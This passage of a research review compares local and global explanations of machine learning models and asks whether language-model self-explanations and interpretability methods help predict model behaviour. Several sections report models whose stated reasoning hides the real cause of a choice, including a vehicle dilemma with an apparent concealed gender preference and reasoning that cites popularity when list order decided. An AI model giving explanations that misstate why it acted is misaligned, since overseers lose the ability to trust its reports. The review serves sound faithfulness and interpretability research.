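If explanations of single cases often fail to carry over to other cases, a description of the whole model might work better, but few studies have compared the two on the same prediction task. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image classifier would label each of 40 pictures "zebra". One group got no explanation and was right 69% of the time. A second group saw how much concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" generally contribute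 to the label, and was right 65% of the time. A third group saw this global explanation plus the scores of the same concepts for each picture, and was right 82% of the time.

The result seems to favour local explanations, but participants saw them for the same pictures on which they had to predict the model's answer. Someone who saw that stripes had pushed the model strongly towards "zebra" had nearly been given that answer. On the 11 pictures that the model got wrong, the third group's lead over the first was only six points and could be due to chance. No group received local explanations alone. The researchers had also chosen many borderline pictures, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey, for which general facts about the model are little help.

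Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, come closest to a fair comparison. Their 173 participants predicted whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake, a task that people do only slightly better than chance. Participants then edited the review to change the model's classification without changing the experience the review described. This is close to the counterfactual test that Doshi-Velez and Kim first proposed. Participants saw explanations only during training, and they saw a test review after every two training reviews so that they had less time to forget.

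One of the models was BERT, a neural network for text. Some groups saw local highlights from LIME or integrated gradients. Others saw highlights based on a global surrogate, a linear model that agreed with BERT on 88% of a separate set of reviews. One of these groups also got a list of the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict.

| Explanation in training | Correct predictions | Verdicts changed in the test |
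|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from the surrogate | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Highlights from the surrogate and word lists | 55.7% | 31.6% |

No explanation, local or global, reliably improved predictions. The prediction scores include guesses from early in training, which may have made any gain look smaller. But people who had seen the word lists changed the model's verdict far more often than the group without explanations, and this difference was reliable. The word lists apply to every review, so people could use them on reviews they had never seen.

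Other comparisons rely on what people say about explanations. Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, showed each of 50 people a local explanation for some patients (the path behind the predicted risk of heart disease) and a global one for others (all the rules for high risk). Most preferred the global explanations. Participants rated whether they understood how the model would behave for another patient, but they never had to predict it. Radensky, Downey and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, asked 30 researchers whether explanations helped them anticipate what a paper recommender would suggest next, and found no reliable difference between local, global and combined explanations. According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable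 AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), adding global explanations improved understanding in some studies and only added to people's workload in others.

### Does predicting a model mean understanding it?

Someone can predict a model well while being wrong about how it works. A person who believes that the lender looks only at income would score 75% on the eight possible loan applicants, higher than most groups scored in these experiments. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some of the people who predicted the simulated AI well described the wrong rule.

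A person can also know something useful about a model and still predict it badly. Arora and colleagues argue that people may learn a few of a model's associations without learning how it combines them. The participants with word lists predicted verdicts no better than the others, but they knew which words to change, which a test of prediction alone would have missed.

Colin and colleagues defend prediction as a measure by arguing that people call a linear classifier interpretable because they can form an idea of how it works and use that idea to predict its outputs for new inputs. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* makes a more modest case, treating prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. If an explanation doesn't help people predict a simple model in a controlled setting, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice.

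This modest defence is more convincing, but it needs well-chosen test cases, such as the two loan applicants that the person who thinks the model uses only income would get wrong. Researchers can include such cases when they know the model's rule, as they do for the loan model. They usually don't know the rule a large neural network follows, so they can't be sure their test would reveal that someone misunderstands how the network works.

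## Can a language model make itself predictable by explaining its answers?

A language model is a neural network that produces text, so unlike a decision tree, it can explain its answers in words. Researchers judge these *self-explanations* by whether they help an observer predict how the model will answer other questions. So far, self-explanations have helped other language models predict answers on short, structured tasks. They have helped people very little, and they have not helped at all with unexpected responses to real users' prompts.

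### Answers that contradict their explanations

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) began this line of work by applying the counterfactual test to explanations that language models write freely. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that a BLT contains bacon and that people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that it isn't, so the explanation gave a wrong idea of the model even though it was factually correct.

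To test explanations in bulk, Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions for each one. Human annotators then decided which answer the explanation implied, using common knowledge where it left something out. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can use chopsticks, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks, so the annotators would set that question aside. The remaining questions gave two measures:

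precision = share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the implied answer

generality = 1 − average similarity between two of the remaining questions

On yes-or-no questions of general knowledge, the precision of GPT-4's explanations was 81% to 84%, and that of GPT-3.5's was about 77%. Precision showed no clear difference between explanations written before the answer, as step-by-step reasoning, and those written afterwards. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how convincing people found it was at most 0.02, although different people's ratings of the same explanations correlated at almost 0.4. Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make it more predictable.

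A precision of about 80% is hard to interpret because the study had no group that predicted without explanations. As a check, Chen and colleagues made models justify the answer they had rejected, and precision fell from 83% to 38%. So the measure can detect a bad explanation, but it doesn't show how much a normal explanation adds to what an observer could guess from the original answer alone.

### Normalized simulatability gain

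Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing comparison. Their measure, *normalized simulatability gain*, divides the ordinary gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If explanations raise a predictor's accuracy from 70% to 80%, they remove a third of its errors, so the normalized gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third. A rise from 90% to 95% is smaller in points but removes half of the errors. A normalized gain of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative gain means that the explanations made the predictor less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when accuracy without explanations is already high. At 98%, a one-point change in accuracy with explanations moves the normalized gain by 0.5.

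Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Six datasets contained records of people, such as heart patients, employees or bank customers, and each model gave a yes-or-no verdict on a short description. The seventh contained dilemmas about whom a vehicle should spare. In the first six, both cases in a pair came from the real data and differed in at most two features, so two heart patients might differ only in age and blood pressure. Five other language models saw the tested model's verdict on one case and predicted its verdict on the other, with and without its explanation.

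Keeping the differences small makes the test measure the explanation rather than what else the observer knows about the model. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird outweighs a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, an observer also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation doesn't include. Using real records also avoids impossible patients, which an earlier method of generating changes produced when Mayne and colleagues applied it to the breast cancer data.

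Explanations from each of the 18 models raised the predictors' average accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 points depending on the model, a normalized gain of 11.0% to 36.5%. Averaged over all models, the normalized gain ranged from 6.0% on the dilemmas to 42.8% on a diabetes dataset. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family wrote more helpful explanations than smaller ones, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

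No explanation could make these models fully predictable, because a language model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Based on many runs of each model, an ideal predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have a normalized gain of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma-3-27B. The actual gains were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

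### When the stated principle fails

Even when explanations improve predictions on average, many individual explanations can make them worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. Between 5% and 15% of explanations did so, depending on the model. The smallest Qwen model had the highest rate, 15.1%, and the rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%.

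GPT-5.2 gave one of its misleading explanations for a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women. Under that principle, the vehicle should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Someone who assumed that GPT-5.2 preferred to spare women would have predicted both of its choices, but two answers are not enough to establish that it has this preference.

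The results for the dilemma suggest that the model conceals a bias, but those for the other datasets mostly don't fit that pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, a difference in education or occupation made a highly misleading explanation more likely, while a difference in sex, race or age did not. In the breast cancer data, a difference in radiation therapy raised that risk by 83%, but a difference in the degree of malignancy, the feature that most influenced the verdicts, barely changed it. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly have trouble describing how they use relevant features. However, their tests gave the models no obvious reason to hide anything, so the results may not apply when a model has such a reason.

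### Does the explanation have to come from the model itself?

Self-explanations might help predict a model's answers only because any sensible explanation of a case would. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family.

| Family | Normalized gain, own explanation | Normalized gain, outside explanation |
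|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every family, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have *privileged access*, or information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. But the differences are only 1.7 to 4.3 points, and explanations from an outside model that saw only the case and the answer produced 88% to 95% of the gain. Another capable model could therefore have written most of what helped the predictors, such as which symptoms usually point to heart disease.

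This weakens the claim in the paper's title that the gain measures faithfulness. Parcalabescu and Frank, in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, had already argued that earlier tests of faithfulness only compare a model's outputs with one another. Such tests can show that a model is consistent, but not that its explanation describes the model's inner workings. The objection also applies to normalized simulatability gain, which uses only answers and explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness, and a gain is direct evidence only of usefulness.

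### People become more confident but hardly more accurate

All the predictors in that experiment were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and a "robot's" answer, which came from GPT-4. They predicted the robot's answer to a follow-up question and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, first without the robot's explanation and then with it.

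Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 14 more correct predictions in 700. This is a normalized gain of 5%, less than half that of the least helpful model in Mayne and colleagues' study. The gain could be due to chance, and some of it may come from practice, because the explanations always came second. But average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. Someone who relies on a model because its explanations seem clear may therefore feel much surer of what it will do without being much better at predicting it.

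The kind of follow-up question made more difference to accuracy than the explanation did:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "some" or "all" | 82% | 84% |
| Reverses an assumption | 36% | 40% |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
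| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |

Participants also wrote down how they had reached their predictions. They did well when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. If the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't mention, they had to guess. Persuasive details sometimes misled them. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that the robot would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth present this as a case where an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

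Two language models that took the same test gained far more than people did. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by 30 to 32 points on average and the stronger model's by 15 to 16. Part of this difference may arise because the human participants had to guess every time, while the language models seem to have been free to decline. Without explanations, the weaker model scored only 40.5% on the questions with added facts, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it probably declined often and lost the points. An explanation could then raise its score merely by leading it to answer.

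The language models were also poor substitutes for the participants. On the items that people had judged, a model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but their annotators only had to decide what an explanation implied, which is a narrower task than predicting what a model will do.

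### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Researchers like to use language models as predictors, or *simulators*, because they are cheap and can take thousands of tests. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché and colleagues show that these simulators can score highly without using the explanations. They tested explanations of small text classifiers rather than self-explanations, but the problem could arise with any explanation that a language model reads.

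The classifiers sorted texts such as film reviews, news items and short biographies. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the classifier got half of the test items wrong, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Yet simulators that saw only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's output, scored above 70% on several datasets. To reach 70%, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if they matched all its correct answers. The likely reason is that texts which confuse one program also confuse another.

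Explanations changed few of the simulators' predictions. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the classifier's dentist class with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth". Another listed "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against that class. Simulators averaged 71.2% with either method. Explicitly telling simulators to imitate the classifier generally made their predictions worse.

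An earlier study had tried to prevent this shortcut by hiding the names of the classes. A simulator that has to choose between "Class_0" and "Class_1" can't answer from its own knowledge and has to learn what the labels mean. But an explanation can reveal the meaning. Poché and colleagues invented an explanation that only names the concept "surgeon" whenever the classifier outputs "Class_0". It contained no information about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it beat every genuine method. Replacing the word with a synonym wouldn't solve the problem, because the synonym would reveal the label too.

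The simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger ones may make better use of explanations. Poché and colleagues recommend including many of the classifier's errors, using tasks that simulators can't easily solve themselves, and always testing an explanation that only leaks the label. In their results, explanations helped most clearly on texts with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

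The shortcut doesn't by itself inflate the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, because a simulator that ignores explanations scores the same with and without them. But explanations may still affect their results by helping a simulator solve the task itself. For example, an explanation that points out an overlooked symptom may help the simulator reach a better diagnosis and so agree more often with a capable model. This would explain why outside explanations worked nearly as well as the model's own.

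### Step-by-step reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Hong and Roth compared several kinds of explanation on the same task. Three models with seven or eight billion parameters answered questions about a passage, or declined if it didn't contain the answer. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's accuracy.

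| Explanation | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The most influential sentence of the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's explanation after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The most influential evidence, rewritten more fluently | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The most influential words | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Quoting one sentence selected by an attribution method helped far more than the explanation a model wrote after its answer. Reasoning helped most, although it had shown no clear advantage in the earlier studies of general-knowledge questions. The shared passage may be the reason, because reasoning can provide information about the passage as well as about the model. In one case, GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would give a founding date for an Office of Eastern Medicine. The model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned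 an Office of Western Medicine but no Eastern one. With that reasoning, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

One model's reasoning also helped to predict other models' answers. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points, and its predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the benefit was therefore not specific to Llama.

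Researchers may have less reasoning to read in future, because more capable models may be able to solve hard problems without writing out their steps.

### Explanations of unexpected behaviour

Medical records and quiz questions are tidier than what people ask language models. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had another language model look for unexpected responses. This second model then edited the prompts to find out what had caused those responses, and sampled many new responses to each version.

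In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a line of code that returns a random whole number from 2 to 11. It gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. The code's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the mistake to one of 30 responses, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

Karvonen and colleagues then asked two Qwen models to explain their behaviour, and gave the explanations to five simulators of varying strength. The simulators had to judge whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. They already had the whole conversation, and the explanations did not improve their predictions.

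Visible reasoning can also leave out the cause of a model's choice. A smaller Qwen model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning referred to the show's popularity. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only four of 30 responses. Anyone who believed the reasoning would have expected the order to make no difference.

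### Why the results differ

| Study | What the model answered | What came next | Predictor | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Yes-or-no questions about short cases | A similar case from the data | Five models | 3.8 to 10.8 |
| Hong and Roth | Yes-or-no general-knowledge questions | A changed question | 28 people | 2.0 |
| Hong and Roth | The same | The same | Two models | 15 to 32 |
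| *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* | Questions about a passage | Another question about it | One model | 2.8 to 24.0 |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Prompts that led to unexpected responses | An edited prompt | Five models | None |

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from that of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks differ. A verdict on a heart patient usually follows from well-known medical facts, so a model that recites those facts will often describe its own behaviour correctly. Common sense of this kind fails to predict unexpected responses. Few people would guess, for example, that a show's position in a list decides a model's choice, and the model's own explanation was no better a guide. If this is right, self-explanations help least when a response is unexpected, which is when an observer most needs them.

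How much an explanation helps also depends on what predictors have already seen. In the records task they saw only a description and a verdict, so an explanation could add a lot. In the conversations they saw a long response, which may already contain whatever the model would put in its explanation. The strongest simulators predicted well from the conversation alone.

Hong and Roth's weaker language model gained twice as much as the stronger one, probably because it had more room to improve. Normalizing the gain corrects for different starting points but not for different abilities to use an explanation. Limited room to improve doesn't explain the small gain among people, whose accuracy was only 61.4%. They may have found it hard to apply one explanation to a new question, as many participants did in the earlier experiments with highlights and heatmaps. The study included only 28 volunteers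 and one explained model, so gains could be larger for other people or newer models.

The most faithful kind of explanation may vary from one model to another, so a result for one model and one kind of explanation is weak evidence about others. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) tested three kinds on judging whether a text is favourable. For Llama 2, the most faithful kind was an edit that would reverse the verdict; for Mistral, a list of important words; and for Falcon 40B, a version of the text with the important words removed.

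### Training a model to be predictable

If a test can score a model's explanations, developers can train the model to score well on that test. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which proposes this kind of training, points out that an explanation can be good even if the behaviour it describes is bad. A model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb" follows a poor policy. But if the model explains this policy accurately, people can predict which harmless requests it will refuse and which dangerous ones it will accept.

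Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models on questions with a planted cue, such as the remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Run the model on the question with the cue and without it.
2. Give its reasoning about the version with the cue to a simulator, which predicts its answer without the cue.
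3. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, for example to admit that the professor's opinion changed its answer, until the simulator predicts correctly or ten attempts have failed.
4. Train the model to produce reasoning that passed the test and to avoid reasoning that failed it.

The training doesn't discourage the model from deferring to professors. It only rewards the model for revealing when it does. The simulator's score has to reward both the detection of real influence and the absence of false alarms:

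score = √(share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers recognized)

A simulator that always suspects the cue detects every influenced answer but misjudges all the others, so it scores zero. Training raised the score by 35 points, but training on cues that favour an answer did not carry over to cues that argue against one. On follow-up questions without planted cues, accuracy rose by only two points. A planted cue gives the model one known influence to report, whereas its answer to an ordinary question may depend on many things. Hase and Potts also chose follow-up questions on which the simulator and the model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't succeed by solving the task itself.

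Karvonen and colleagues used the results of their edited prompts to train models in two ways. They taught some models to write full explanations of their behaviour. These explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones worse, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. Other models learned only to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a particular edit would change their behaviour, and this worked better. Before training, the smaller of two Qwen models almost always answered that its verdict on a moral question would change if the user had not given an opinion. After training, which included no planted opinions, it gave that answer for 82% of the verdicts that depended on the opinion and 9% of those that didn't.

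The trained models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had only read the conversation. Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether these predictions relied on self-knowledge. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen's behaviour, and then did the same with data about Llama's. In both cases the other model predicted as well as the model itself, so the experiment found no sign that self-knowledge helped. The researchers allow that a model might predict itself better than another model can if there were more data, once both have learned its general habits.

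## Does looking inside a neural network explain one output or the whole network?

A language model's account of its own answer may have little to do with the calculation that produced it. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study the calculation directly. Their most detailed explanations are local, each covering one prompt. This is because different parts of a network matter for different prompts, even though a trained network uses the same parameters for every input.

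Most language models are transformers. Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through two kinds of layers. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process the information at each position. An MLP consists of neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for combinations of neurons that respond to only one thing, such as the word "digital". They call these combinations features, but "internal features" is clearer, since a model's inputs are also called features.

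### A graph of one output

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, published a way to trace how internal features lead to an output. As Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Circuit Tracing*, one makes an *attribution graph* as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the MLPs. It learns to reproduce their outputs from a large dictionary of internal features, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero for any one token. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million internal features, of which about 235 were active per token.
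2. Run the original model on one prompt. Hold the attention patterns at the values they took, and add a correction wherever the substitute's result differs from the original's. On this prompt, the two now give exactly the same output.
3. Calculate the influence of each active internal feature on later ones and on the output.
4. Remove whatever has little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and the share of behaviour explained by a fifth.
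5. Label the remaining internal features, group similar ones, and test the result by intervention. If the graph is right, suppressing a group in the original model should change the later groups and the output accordingly.

The influence in step 3 is a simple product:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight of the connection from s to t

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed some paths that estimated the size of the sum and another that computed its last digit. When the researchers suppressed the internal features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Someone with the graph could have predicted which digit would change, but not always what it would change to.

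### Why the graph is local

*Circuit Insights* (2025) separates the product into a weight, which is the same for every prompt, and an activation, which depends on the prompt. In the loan model, all three weights are always 1, but a "no" counts as 0. So a graph for the applicant who lacks only long employment would have arrows from income and payments and none from employment. It would explain her score correctly but leave out a third of the bank's rule.

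Attribution graphs have the same gap, because by default they show only active internal features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognizes a name. Explaining why the model gave a false answer instead of declining requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were inactive, which the default graph doesn't show.

Another reason is that the corrections in step 2 are specific to one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the substitute therefore behaves identically to the original only on that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also ran a substitute without corrections or fixed attention, for a smaller model with 18 layers. It chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident.

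In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team reported that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Attention causes many of the failures. When the model correctly answered "B" to a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

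Even on the prompt it was built for, a graph predicts the effects of changing internal features better in the layers just after the change than in the final output. The substitute and the original responded similarly one layer after a change, but their responses differed more with every further layer.

### Dictionaries and simulated neurons

The dictionary in step 1 covers all prompts, so it is global in a sense. But it only describes what the network can represent and doesn't explain how the network computes each output. Knowing that a model has an internal feature for basketball isn't enough to predict when the model will answer "basketball".

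The entries can also be too narrow for a person's question. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no internal feature that was active for all twelve. Larger dictionaries split such concepts further. The relevant entries are also hard to pick out. According to a 2026 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of activations, many of which concern only syntax or wording.

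With so many entries, researchers need one program to write the descriptions and another to check them. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known check, *simulation scoring*. OpenAI's GPT-4 read texts marked with a neuron's activations and described what the neuron responds to. A simulator, given only the description, then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This method applies forward simulation to a neuron instead of a whole model.

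OpenAI published GPT-4's descriptions of every neuron in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with a score for each description. The company acknowledged in its announcement that the vast majority scored poorly and that GPT-4's descriptions were worse than those written by people. Simulation scoring also favours descriptions that are too broad, as long as they cover every case in which a feature is active. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of an internal feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers cases in which the feature is inactive.

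Automated scores have improved since 2023. Ameisen and colleagues found that larger dictionaries scored better on two automated measures, and that their internal features scored much better than raw neurons. They still generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, but people also mislabel features. From examples of text alone, the researchers thought one feature represented any sum that ends in 5, when it represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Someone who relied on that label would wrongly expect the feature to be active for 7 + 8. Even a perfect score would show only that one can predict when a feature is active, not what the model will write.

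### Reading the weights for every prompt

If activations make the graph local, an obvious remedy is to ignore them and read only the weights. Each internal feature writes to a channel that all layers share, and later ones read from it. The weight of a direct connection depends on how far the two directions agree:

weight from s to t = (direction in which s writes) · (direction in which t reads)

The channel has far fewer dimensions than there are internal features, so the features' directions must overlap. Suppose three features share a channel with two dimensions. At best, their directions are 120 degrees apart, and the dot product of each pair is cos 120° = −0.5. When one feature is fully active, anything that reads either of the others also receives −0.5. Researchers call this *interference*. Two internal features that are never active together can have a large weight between them that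 never affects an output.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found clear cases of misleading weights in a one-layer network with 2.9 million parameters. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions" as the next token, but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so a person who read that weight as a rule would make a wrong prediction every time.

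The small network has about 331 million weights when its connections are written out separately. The researchers ranked these weights by their average effect on the output and removed the weakest. They could remove 70% with almost no loss of accuracy, but that leaves about 99 million. They estimate that the 2.4% of weights that help most provide 90% of the total benefit. That is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network.

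Ameisen and colleagues tried a different filter, which gives more weight to connections between internal features that are often active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But if one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the filter discards a connection that matters.

Reading the weights worked better on a narrow subject. The researchers took the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only internal features that were active on at least ten of the prompts. Most of the remaining connections were interpretable, and together they formed a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Someone who studied them would know which shortcuts Claude 3.5 Haiku combines for any sum in this range, which no single graph could show.

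### Networks with few connections

One can train a network to be less tangled from the start instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program.

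For each task, the researchers looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could still do it. They froze every other part at its average activation so it couldn't respond to the input. At equal accuracy, circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary, dense ones. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

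The circuits were sufficient for the task, because the model still did it when everything else was frozen. They were also necessary, because freezing only the circuit severely impaired performance. However, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* cites a replication by Drori, who found that such circuits can be small and readable but still unfaithful to the model's computation.

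More convincingly, Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict a mistake. The circuit decided whether a list in a program needed one closing bracket or two. It measured the depth of nesting by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Explanations of single cases often fail to support this kind of prediction about new inputs. But the prediction came from specialists who had spent about a day on each circuit and had chosen circuits that looked simple. Nobody compared the predictions of people who had seen the circuit with those of people who hadn't.

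A circuit explains one task, so it covers more than an attribution graph but much less than the whole network. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, but the task uses only nine of them. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied what single weights do across all of a model's training text. They removed one weight at a time, and a language model wrote rules for where the removal would matter, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows the share of non-zero weights with a rule that passed.

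| Model | On the text used to write the rule | Reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 12.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but even in the best model, most non-zero weights have no short rule that holds on new text. The first column shows how misleading it can be to check a description against the same examples used to write it. Because a rule identifies where a weight matters but not what it does, a person who knew the rule could predict that removing the weight would have an effect, but not what the effect would be.

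Sparse models are easier to read, but they also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers have begun to train sparse models alongside dense ones, with a translation between the two. Changing the sparse model's record of the quotation mark also changed which mark the dense model predicted.

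### From one prompt to many

Researchers who want to explain existing models have to combine many local explanations, and the results depend on the size of the parts they divide the model into. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of six tasks, in five models. They then measured what share of each circuit consisted of parts that appeared in the circuits for at least half of the examples of the same task. The median share was 89% when the parts were whole attention heads and MLPs, and 4% when they were single neurons.

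The large parts recur because the models use them for almost everything. Disabling a task's own circuit of large parts lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than disabling another task's circuit. Circuits of neurons were specific to their tasks, but very few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Neither kind of circuit helps a person much in predicting how a model will handle a new example of the same task.

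One reason may be that a single task can involve several mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as the same question about two people or three. Each circuit also worked for the other variant in only 43 pairs. In one task, a model had to recall which object was in which box. The circuit for the first object in the list reproduced 93% of the model's performance on that object but only 27% on the eighth.

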